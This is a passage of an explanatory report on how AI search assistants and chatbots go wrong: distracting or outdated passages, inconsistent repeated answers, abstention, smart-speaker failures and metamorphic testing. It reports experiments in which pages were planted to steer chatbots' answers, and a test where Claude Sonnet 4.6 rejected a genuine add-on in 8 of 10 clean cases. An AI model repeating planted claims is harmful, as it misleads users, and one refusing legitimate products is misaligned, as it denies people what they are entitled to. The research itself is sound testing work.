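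The researchers also asked the chatbot 533 questions it should have declined, on unrelated subjects such as sport and banking. The version with GPT-4o-mini declined 532 of them, while the versions with Gemma 2 and Mistral answered more than a quarter.

Health workers in two districts of Uttar Pradesh also recorded 1,026 spoken questions in Hindi. Most recognition errors were in medical terms. "Colostrum", a mother's first milk, became "chlorostem", and "asphyxia" became "X physia". The transcripts led to 4% to 8% more "no answer" replies.

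The results for typed questions probably overstate how much trouble ordinary mistakes cause, because some altered versions had errors in nearly every word. The five models were also small, chosen because they were practical to run.

### Distracting passages

A search that finds the right passage can still cause errors by returning other passages with it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) showed how badly one extra sentence could mislead the systems of the time. They used questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer.

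Software first changed the details of a question, for example turning "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a question about NBC and foreign television. It then combined the new question with a made-up answer, "Central Park," to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." People corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer, and the researchers added what was left to the end of the paragraph.

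In another example, the paragraph described John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A system correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

The average F1 score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the passage included whichever of up to five added sentences harmed each system's score most. Adding one of these sentences at random still reduced the average to about 47, but lowered people's scores only from 92.6 to 89.2. The systems seem to have relied heavily on matching words, regardless of whether the added sentence answered the question.

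Language models have improved greatly since 2017, but irrelevant text can still distract them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by a new model's developers, compares the model's accuracy on factual questions with and without documents that don't contain the answer. Adding the documents lowered its scores by 30% to 40% of their original value. Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents reduced the loss to 10%. This was a base model, not yet trained to be an assistant, so finished assistants may do better.

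A passage can also be true and closely related to the question, but about the wrong year, place or person. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 959 multiple-choice questions. One type asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. The true but misleading passage gives the wage for another date or state, while a false passage gives that same wrong figure for the date and state in the question.

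The researchers tested six publicly downloadable models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only questions that each model could answer correctly from memory. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported:

| Passages supplied | True but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading and correct passages | 0.9% | 21.0% |

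True passages about something else caused almost no trouble once the correct passage was also retrieved. False passages caused more, especially when they came first. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came before the correct one, and 3.9% of the time when it came after.

But putting the best passage first won't always help. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that models answered best when the useful passages came last and worst when they were in the middle. Its tests mixed useful passages with distracting ones, whereas the false passages in *MisleadQA* directly contradicted the correct ones.

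The models often failed to notice that a passage was about something else, even though each passage stated its date, place or subject. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly, the models recognised only 62.4% of such passages. When a model recognised the mismatch but had no other passage, it still gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only passages that applied to the question roughly halved these errors, mainly because they declined to answer more often. With this instruction, they also got fewer questions right when they had the correct passage.

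### Outdated pages and unopened results

A web page may be correct when it is written but wrong by the time a system finds it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed too recently for the models they tested to have learned the changes in training. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer questions about these facts using its own web search.

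In a test dated 8 August 2026, Luna was asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It replied that he was, citing an old article on PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

In 53.6% of the cases where Luna searched, it answered from snippets, the short extracts shown in search results, without opening a page. It was still right 93.5% of the time when it answered a direct question.

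For each fact, the researchers also gave Luna and six other model set-ups the same list of saved search results. Answers that relied on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports questions, the rates among the six other set-ups were 20.2% and 2.1%.

The models may have opened pages more often for certain kinds of question, so these comparisons don't prove that opening a page prevents mistakes. But a more direct test suggests that it helps. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant Wikipedia page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims. When the researchers gave it the page, it accepted none. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 when given the page.

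When Qwen3-8B failed, the footballer's new club initially ranked above his old one in the model's upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The page had influenced the model without fully overriding the prompt's information about the old club. For some of the longer tasks, repeating the user's request after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures.

A tester who counts a page as found whenever it appears in the search results will overestimate *r*, because the model may never read the part that contains the answer.

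### Pages planted to influence answers

Companies, governments and pranksters can publish pages in the hope that an assistant will repeat them. BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this with an article on his own website that named him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented contest in South Dakota as evidence. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records the incident in February 2026.

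Germain's article had hardly any competition, because reliable sources had no reason to discuss the subject. A Business Insider reporter later published a rival claim, but it didn't displace Germain's. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his story by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings, ran a larger test with an invented maker of luxury paperweights. It published conflicting stories about the fake company and asked eight AI products 56 questions. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, almost all the products used made-up details from other sites, even though the fake company's official page denied them. But Ahrefs had invented the official page too, so the products had no genuine source to check. The results may not apply to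 established companies that many independent sites discuss.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested how planted pages affect 13 models' recommendations about health, money, law and computing by inserting the pages into real search results. The models recommended what the planted pages promoted in between 0.0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash). Because the researchers guaranteed that the pages would appear in the results, these rates don't measure how often ordinary users receive manipulated recommendations.

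Several sources that seemed to agree influenced the models more than a single source did, but repeating the same source made no difference. Agreement is normally a good reason to trust a claim, but only if the sources are independent. A model that counts agreeing pages without checking where their information came from can mistake one person's claim for a consensus.

An assistant that does more research can still be misled. "Deep research" systems run many searches and write a long report, but *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that even limited exposure to misleading pages could lead them to false conclusions. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, government-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. NPR also cites unpublished research that found AI tools make more errors on subjects with many questionable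 sources and few reliable ones.

Search companies try to keep planted pages out of their results. Google's spam policies forbid attempts to manipulate its AI answers as well as its ordinary rankings. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and it may rank offending sites lower or remove them. In May 2026 it clarified that the policies cover AI answers but added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

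Companies also correct individual answers once someone reports them. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them. This protects people who ask the same questions later, but not people who ask about false stories that nobody has reported.

Developers can also instruct a model to examine its sources and compare them with others. Chen and colleagues found that such instructions reduced the number of manipulated recommendations but didn't eliminate them. Too much suspicion also causes errors. In a separate test about installing add-ons for AI assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine product in 8 of 10 cases where the researchers had planted nothing. In the same test, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fake add-ons in 17 of 18 cases, although GPT-5.4 mini had resisted almost all of the planted recommendations in the main test.

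## Different answers to a repeated question, and when to give none

A person who doubts an answer may repeat the question word for word and get a different answer. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false. For some claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Its accuracy was about 80%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so its accuracy corrected for guessing was (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 60%.

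### Why identical questions get different answers

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random from the likely ones, because always taking the likeliest can make the text repetitive. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how much chance is involved. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*(*i*), the software adjusts it like this:

adjusted *p*(*i*) = *p*(*i*)^(1/*T*) / sum over all tokens *j* of *p*(*j*)^(1/*T*)

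Suppose an answer depends on one token, and the model gives the right token a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a user who asked five times would get the same answer every time in only 9% of cases. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the wrong token falls to 31%, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. If the wrong token had been the more likely one, a temperature near 0 would have made the model wrong almost every time.

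Answers can vary even at a temperature of 0. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can affect the order of addition. The resulting difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

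When an assistant searches the web, the same search may return different evidence later the same day, because publishers add and edit pages and search engines change their rankings. A router can also send a repeated question to a different model, since its choice may depend on the earlier conversation or how much the user has already asked that day.

Companies also change models, instructions and search tools without telling users. These changes can improve most answers but make some correct ones wrong. A developer who builds on a model can often request a fixed version and switch off web search, which removes two of these causes. Someone testing a phone app or smart speaker usually can't do either.

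Random choice produces different answers within minutes, in no particular order, while an update tends to produce a lasting change from a certain date. To tell them apart, a tester needs to ask each question several times a day over many days.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun asking chatbots the same questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks and 22 questions, which range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, the chatbots are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the questioning began in mid-July.

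Full Fact's staff marked the responses by hand against benchmark answers. They judged whether each response was accurate and up to date, and whether it made its sources and uncertainty clear. A criterion called civic responsibility covered whether the chatbot was balanced on political questions and whether it amplified misinformation. The last criterion was consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone asks in different ways. This is broader than the consistency across paraphrases discussed earlier.

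The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. They did worse when a fact had changed or the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several gave one country's rules as if they applied to the whole UK.

Several chatbots, asked when England last won a major football trophy, answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber. The right answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

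The answers could switch like this even if the chatbot never changed. A chatbot that chose "2022" at random 30% of the time would be wrong on about 21 of the 70 days, with the errors scattered throughout. The chatbot might also have searched on some days and relied on its memory on others. We can't tell which explanation is right from one answer per day.

Gemini made a different kind of mistake on 4 August, when it reported that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included people who had arrived on 1 August. Most of the chatbots' answers to this question were right.

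Other errors came from outdated information. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

These examples show why consistency over time needs a different test from consistency across paraphrases. A chatbot that kept naming Starmer all summer would have been consistent, but wrong from the day he left office. Testers therefore need to mark each response against the right answer on the date it was given.

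Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often these chatbots give wrong answers in general, and Full Fact chose subjects that matter to British public life, several of which had changed recently. The test's strength is that it repeated the questions, because a tester who asked about the football trophy only once might have recorded any of these chatbots as right or wrong, depending on the day.

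The problem also affects questions about public services, for which the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has built a separate test, CitizenQuery-UK. The institute's director of research, Elena Simperl, says developers need to address "high levels of inconsistency" before anyone can use language models safely in such services.

### Asking again after a fact check appears

In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own articles on them. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. Full Fact (2026) reported on 28 August that multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors.

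Questions asked before and after a fact check appears test different abilities. Beforehand, a search may find only posts that repeat the claim, so a good system has to detect that the evidence is weak and say that it can't confirm the story. Afterwards, a page with the correction exists, so a wrong answer means that either the search missed the page or the model ignored or discounted it.

A count of errors isn't an error rate, and the test used false claims chosen for checking, as in the propaganda test described earlier. Differences between the answers before and after publication may also have arisen because other news organisations corrected the same story in the meantime, or because a chatbot changed its answer by chance. Asking each question ten times at each stage would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

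### Simple requests that fail on smart speakers

Since Google and Amazon began moving their assistants to language models, some owners of smart speakers have complained that requests the old assistants handled easily now fail. The evidence consists of these complaints, mostly Reddit posts that technology websites picked up. They don't show how often requests fail, because people whose speakers work rarely post about it and nobody counted how many requests succeeded.

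In January 2026, a user asked Gemini for Home, the new assistant on Google's speakers, to play white noise. It replied that it could only broadcast messages, then played the noise after some encouragement, according to Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026). In March, another user asked it to define a word, and it replied that it could translate words but not define them. Google called this a bug and advised users to say "stop" to get out of the loop (Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026)).

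In both cases the assistant had the ability but said it didn't. If "play white noise" is on an intent-based assistant's list of supported requests, it should work every time the request is transcribed correctly. A language model has to infer what it can do from its instructions and the conversation, and it can get this wrong just as it gets other facts wrong.

Google updated Gemini for Home in August to make it better at recognising songs, artists and playlists on Spotify. In November, *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) collected complaints that the assistant was playing the wrong music. A request for "Yellow Submarine" by the Beatles produced an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine", one for "Planet Caravan" by Black Sabbath produced an album named "Black Sabbath" by Ryan Adams, and one for Lana Del Rey produced another artist's song with her name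 in the title.

In these examples, the assistant seems to have kept some of the right words but mixed up which were the artist's name and which were the title. Most of the complaints appeared within 24 hours, which would fit an unannounced update. But one user had described similar trouble almost a month earlier, and Google had not explained the cause when Steele wrote.

Alexa+ has attracted similar complaints. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* describes a user who asked twice for the address of the local post office and both times got the address of a law firm in another town. BGR also cites a March 2026 *Wired* article by Reece Rogers, who asked for a song by Lucy Dacus. Alexa+ searched YouTube for the words "Play a song by Lucy Dacus" instead of playing one.

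These reports don't show whether the new assistants fail more often overall. Android Authority says Gemini is better than the old assistant at understanding context, and people who benefit from that have less reason to complain. A fair comparison would play the same recorded requests to the old and new assistants many times and count the failures.

### When it pays to give no answer

Abstention could prevent some of these errors, but a system that abstains too often isn't much use. The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*c*, and no answer scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the system's answer is right, the average score from answering is:

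*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero, and so better than silence, only if:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 3 and the system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If *c* is 9, as it might be for a question about the dose of a medicine, the threshold is 90%. If *c* is 0, a wrong answer does no harm and the system should always guess.

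Many tests of language models effectively set *c* to 0, because they score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this leads developers to build models that guess. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, to make clear how much confidence an answer requires.

OpenAI published an example that year, using a collection of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but the ranking changes with even a small penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the older model scores 24 − 75*c* per 100 questions and the newer one scores 22 − 26*c*, so the newer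 one is better when *c* exceeds about 0.04.

The same calculation applies to the NewsGuard audits described earlier, in which, according to Desmarais (2025), chatbots stopped declining to answer when they lacked enough information. If all the other answers again debunked the false claims, the chatbots scored 51 − 18*c* in 2024 and 65 − 35*c* in 2025. They got worse if repeating a falsehood does more than 0.82 times as much harm as debunking one does good, which most people would probably accept. The chatbots also differed widely, with Inflection's Pi giving false claims in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%.

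A company can also make a system decline a whole subject, regardless of how likely its answers are to be correct. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that before the UK election of July 2024, Gemini often declined to answer questions about the election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them. A rule like this prevents errors about the election, but it also leaves a voter who only wants to know when the polls close without an answer. By 2026, all five chatbots in Full Fact's test were answering questions about voter ID.

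### Why confidence is misleading on unusual questions

To apply the threshold, a system needs an estimate of *p*. One option is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

A model can be well calibrated on familiar questions and overconfident on unusual ones. The probabilities of its possible answers add up to 100%, so one answer can get a large share because the alternatives score lower, even if the model has learned nothing useful about the subject. Developers also usually check calibration on questions like those in the training data.

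This matters most near the threshold. Suppose *c* is 3 and the system answers questions on which its confidence is 80%. On familiar questions, it is right 80% of the time and gains an average of 0.2 per answer. If only 60% of such answers are right on unusual questions, it loses an average of 0.6 per answer and would have scored higher by not answering.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied how a model can decide which questions to leave unanswered in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of similar questions and questions from other collections. They wanted it to answer as many as possible while getting at least 80% of its answers right. When they used the model's own probabilities to decide which questions it should answer, it could answer only 48%. They then trained a second, much simpler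 model to predict when the first would be wrong, and included in its training some unfamiliar questions from a different source than the test. When they used the second model's predictions instead, the system could answer 56%.

The gain is modest, but the second model needed only examples of how the first model behaved on unfamiliar questions, not examples of the exact kind of unusual question it would later receive.

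Chatbots can also state their confidence in words or numbers, but the number may carry little information. For example, Apple's small on-device model gave nearly every answer a rating of 99 out of 100. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if they all get the same rating. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, makes a related complaint that the chatbots in its daily test sounded equally confident whether the answer was right or out of date.

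### Using disagreement to detect doubt

Random variation in a model's answers can be useful, because a model that gives five different answers to the same question probably lacks the information to answer it correctly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measurement.

Their method has a model answer the same question several times, for example ten, with some randomness switched on. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, while "Rome" goes into another. If *P*(*g*) is the share of the probability that falls in group *g*, the score is:

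semantic entropy = −sum over all groups *g* of *P*(*g*) × log *P*(*g*)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the score is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.3. Without grouping by meaning, ten ways of writing "Paris" would count as ten different answers, and the system might abstain on a question it could answer. The claims that ChatGPT called true five times and false five times would get 0.69, the highest possible score for a question with two possible answers.

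Farquhar and colleagues tested how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. Given one of each, the score rated the wrong answer as more doubtful 79% of the time on average, across 30 combinations of models and question sets. The figure was 69% for the same calculation without grouping, and would be 50% for guessing.

The method takes several times as much computing as a single answer, and it can't detect errors that the model repeats. If a chatbot has learned that Starmer is prime minister and doesn't search, all ten answers may name him, which would give a score of 0. The same could happen if a planted page misleads every attempt. Alexa+ apparently gave the law firm's address each time, so asking again would only have made the mistake look more trustworthy.

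Newer models are much more capable than the ones in that study, but they aren't necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable for reasons such as missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Carefully written instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

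The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that leading models had become better at recalling facts but still gave confident wrong answers "at significant rates", according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### Which failures users forgive

The value of *c* also depends on how a failure affects the user's trust. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 voice assistant users, collected 199 examples of failures from 107 users, and ran a survey on how different failures affected trust.

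People readily forgave an assistant that activated by mistake, since it hadn't stopped them from doing anything. They were also forgiving when their request had two reasonable meanings and the assistant picked the wrong one, and tended to blame themselves. They lost more trust when the assistant kept listening after they had finished speaking, which they saw as a waste of their time.

After a failure, many users stopped using the assistant for that task for a while, then went back to it. They often rebuilt their trust through tasks they considered simple, such as playing music. If that still holds, the complaints about Gemini for Home and Alexa+ are more serious than a wrong song might seem, because users who can't rely on the assistant for music may not go back to asking it harder questions. BGR reports that some Alexa+ users have already returned to the older version.

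An assistant can also try to correct its own mistakes. Earlier research that Baughan and colleagues cite found that people rated an assistant much more highly when it did this, but could rate it lower when it "corrected" something that had been right. The system therefore needs a good estimate of whether it was wrong before it offers a correction, just as it does before abstaining.

The 2023 study dealt with failures that users had noticed. A chatbot's fluent wrong answer may not affect trust, because the user never finds out it was wrong. The 2026 safety report found that people often follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Someone who hears the wrong song knows immediately, but an asylum seeker who reads that the weekly payment is £8.86 has no obvious reason to check.

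## Testing with automatically altered questions

Most of the tests described so far need someone to supply the right answer to every question, which is slow and expensive. Doran and Dahl's volunteers took about 18 months to collect 845 questions and remarks, and a popular assistant receives far more than that every day. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that marking by hand can't supply enough answers. A language model's failures can be rare and depend on the exact phrasing of a question, so a developer might need millions of test questions to be confident in a system. A company that builds a chatbot from an existing model and its own documents usually has no marked answers.

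### Comparing answers with each other

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for ordinary software. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 7,319 still knows that −7,319 has the same square. If a program gives different results for the two numbers, at least one is wrong.

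Let *f*(*x*) be a system's answer to question *x*. A metamorphic relation is a rule of this form:

if *R*(*x*(1), *x*(2)), then *S*(*f*(*x*(1)), *f*(*x*(2)))

If a relation *R* holds between two questions, a relation *S* must hold between their answers. In the simplest case, two questions with the same meaning (*R*) must get the same answer (*S*). The tester writes the rule once, and software can apply it to any number of questions.

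The answers to the original and altered questions don't always have to match. In an example from *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (Tu and Lee, 2025), a search for "all universities in Asia" should return everything that a search for "all universities in Taiwan" returns. Changing "before" to "after" in a question should usually change the answer. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes MRSQLGen, a tool that applies such rules to systems that turn questions into database queries. These systems can produce a query that runs without an error but doesn't answer the user's question.

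### Three relations step by step

To test an assistant on paraphrases, software might rewrite "When is the next solar eclipse?" as "What date is the next eclipse of the sun?", put both questions to the assistant and compare the replies. The test fails if the dates differ, so the tester doesn't need to know the right date. With two versions of each question, the share of tests that pass is the consistency score defined in the first section.

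*Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively* (Chen, Jin and Xie, 2021) describes QAAskeR, a tool that builds new questions from a system's answers. Suppose a system answers "Who wrote *Emma*?" with "Jane Austen". QAAskeR combines the question and answer into the statement "Jane Austen wrote *Emma*". It can turn this statement into "Did Jane Austen write *Emma*?", which the system should answer with "yes". It can also choose "*Emma*" as the expected answer and have a language model write a question for it, such as "What did Jane Austen write?" If the original question is a yes-or-no question, QAAskeR can turn it into an open one.

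"What did Jane Austen write?" is a poor test question if the expected answer is *Emma*, because *Persuasion* is also correct. To filter out bad questions, QAAskeR turns each new question and its expected answer back into a statement and compares it with the original statement, according to Zhu's (2022) slides on the tool. The Austen question would still pass this check, because it and its expected answer become "Jane Austen wrote *Emma*", which matches the original.

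QAAskeR must also recognise the same answer in different words. It finds the closest match for each important word and averages the similarity scores. For "the president of Egypt" and "Egyptian president", the scores are 1.00 and 0.74, giving an average of 0.87. The tool reports a fault only if the average is below 0.6.

When Chen and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a leading research system of the time, its answers conflicted in over 80% of valid cases. According to Zhu, two people inspected samples of the reported faults and judged about 80% to be real, meaning that at least one of the two answers was wrong. Some answers left out information or didn't fit the type of question, and sometimes the system gave no answer to an answerable question. It failed more often when the test switched between open and yes-or-no questions, possibly because its training data for each subject contained mostly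 one type.

The researchers also tried 20 questions on Google Search by hand, and five led to conflicting answers. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Google's AI Overviews didn't exist yet, so the result is weak evidence about Google's answers today.

Adding irrelevant text to a question or its passage shouldn't change the answer either. *QAQA* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that tests for this. For example, a tester might ask, "I heard that the moon has no air, and when is the next solar eclipse?" The assistant should give the same date as it would without the remark about the moon. The added text only has to be irrelevant to the answer, unlike Jia and Liang's sentences, described earlier, which were intended to mislead the system.

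QAQA's developers say that almost 98% of the faults it reports are real. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation*, ran QAQA on a newer version of UnifiedQA and had two researchers check 100 reported faults from each of three question collections. On average, the researchers judged only 38% to be real.

Liu and colleagues counted a reported fault as false if the question was unnatural or irrelevant to the passage, even if the system had answered it wrongly. Their main complaint was that QAQA often joined unrelated topics in one question. This objection is weaker for smart speakers, whose users do sometimes ramble from one topic to another. Liu and colleagues were also comparing QAQA with their own tool, which scored 83%.

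### Choosing what to alter

If software alters questions at random, many of the tests may reveal the same weakness. *QATest* (2022) is designed to produce more varied tests for systems that read a supplied passage, search a large collection or look up facts in a structured database. It guides this process with n-gram coverage, which measures how many different short sequences of words the tests contain, and perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model.

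A tester can also examine one ability at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that arranges tests in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as understanding negation, and the columns are types of test. One type uses simple examples with known answers. Another changes the input in ways that shouldn't affect the output, and a third changes it in ways that should affect the output predictably. A developer learns more about what to fix from failures in the negation row than from a single score for all questions.

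According to the summary of a talk by Ribeiro, in *Beyond Accuracy*, CheckList revealed faults in commercial models from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and in research models, including some that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. One team used CheckList to find new faults in a commercial model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, although the team had already tested the model extensively. In a separate study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

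### More than half a million tests of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tried the method on a much larger scale. They collected 191 relations from a search of 1,024 papers, then ran 561,267 tests using 36 of them. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now several generations old. They had to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence followed from another, rate how positive a text was, and name the relationship between two people or things.

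The tests ran on LLMORPH, a tool described in a separate paper, *LLMORPH* (2025). The tester supplies a model, inputs, task instructions and a choice of relations. LLMORPH alters each input with simple code or a language model, then sends both versions to the model being tested. Another program scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. The default thresholds are 0.8 for counting answers as the same and 0.4 for counting them as different.

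In one example, the passage reads, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque." The question is what geological features glaciers form, and the instructions limit the model to the passage. GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown" at first, but replied "cirque" after LLMORPH added some spaces to the input. Glaciers do carve cirques, but that fact isn't in the passage. LLMORPH detected the conflict without needing a reference answer.

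An average of 18% of tests failed across the 36 relations. Question answering had the lowest failure rate of the four tasks, at 12%. The table shows the rates for some of the changes, with the tasks combined:

| Change to the input | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| None (same input twice) | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | 10% |
| Random sentence added | 11% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Misspelled word | 20% |
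| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |

The first row is a baseline, in which one test in ten failed even though the input didn't change, because the model varied its answer or the software didn't recognise two answers as equivalent. Much of the 17% failure rate for paraphrases may have the same causes. Subtracting the baseline's 10 points from another row's failure rate gives only a rough estimate of the harm a change does, because the mix of tasks varies between rows. Changing the capitalisation seems to have done almost no harm, whereas it ruined the results of one of the older request classifiers described earlier.

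### What the tests found and missed

The researchers used inputs with known answers, so they could also check how well the method detects errors. For question answering, the results were:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic test passed | 67% | 21% |
| Metamorphic test failed | 9% | 3% |

Measured against the known answers, the models got 24% of the original questions wrong. The metamorphic tests flagged only an eighth of these errors (3 of the 24 points), because a model that got the original question wrong usually gave much the same answer to the altered one. But three-quarters of the failed tests involved questions that the models had answered correctly in their original form, so checking only the original answers would have missed these failures.

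Cho and colleagues examined 967 failed tests by hand and judged that 62% revealed real faults. To avoid a sample dominated by a few relations, they chose about three failures from every combination of model, task and relation. A relation that failed a few times counted as much as one that failed thousands of times, so 62% isn't the share of real faults in the whole run.

Liu and colleagues tested QAQA on three question collections, in which 62%, 23% and 29% of the reported faults were real. They gave each collection equal weight, which makes the average 38%. But the collection with the 23% rate produced almost three-quarters of the reports, so the average weighted by number of reports is only 29%.

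The share of false alarms in the LLMORPH tests ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. Developers can therefore avoid many false alarms by choosing relations that work well for their system.

Repeating a failed test doesn't show whether the fault is real. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. In the sample they had examined by hand, the share that failed every time was about the same for real faults (21%) and false alarms (23%). When the alteration was faulty, 46% of tests failed every time, because the question was still faulty on each run. Repetition is better at removing false alarms caused by chance differences in how the model words its answer.

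Later researchers applied the same idea to systems that search documents. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) altered the documents instead of the questions, either before or after the software split them into passages. On average, 5% to 10% of tests failed, depending on the documents and when they were altered. Small typing and formatting changes usually did little harm, but adding false information raised the failure rate to about 27% on one set of documents. The two kinds of test mostly revealed different faults, so developers have reason to use both.

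### Why a test can give the wrong result

Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' sample. In one case, software changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?", a misspelling so severe that failing to recognise it is hardly a fault in the model. Paraphrases can also change a question's meaning. If "the next solar eclipse" becomes the next one the user can see, the two questions can have different correct dates. *AEON* (2022), a method for checking test questions automatically, addresses the broader problem that altered text often contains grammatical errors or words that people rarely use.

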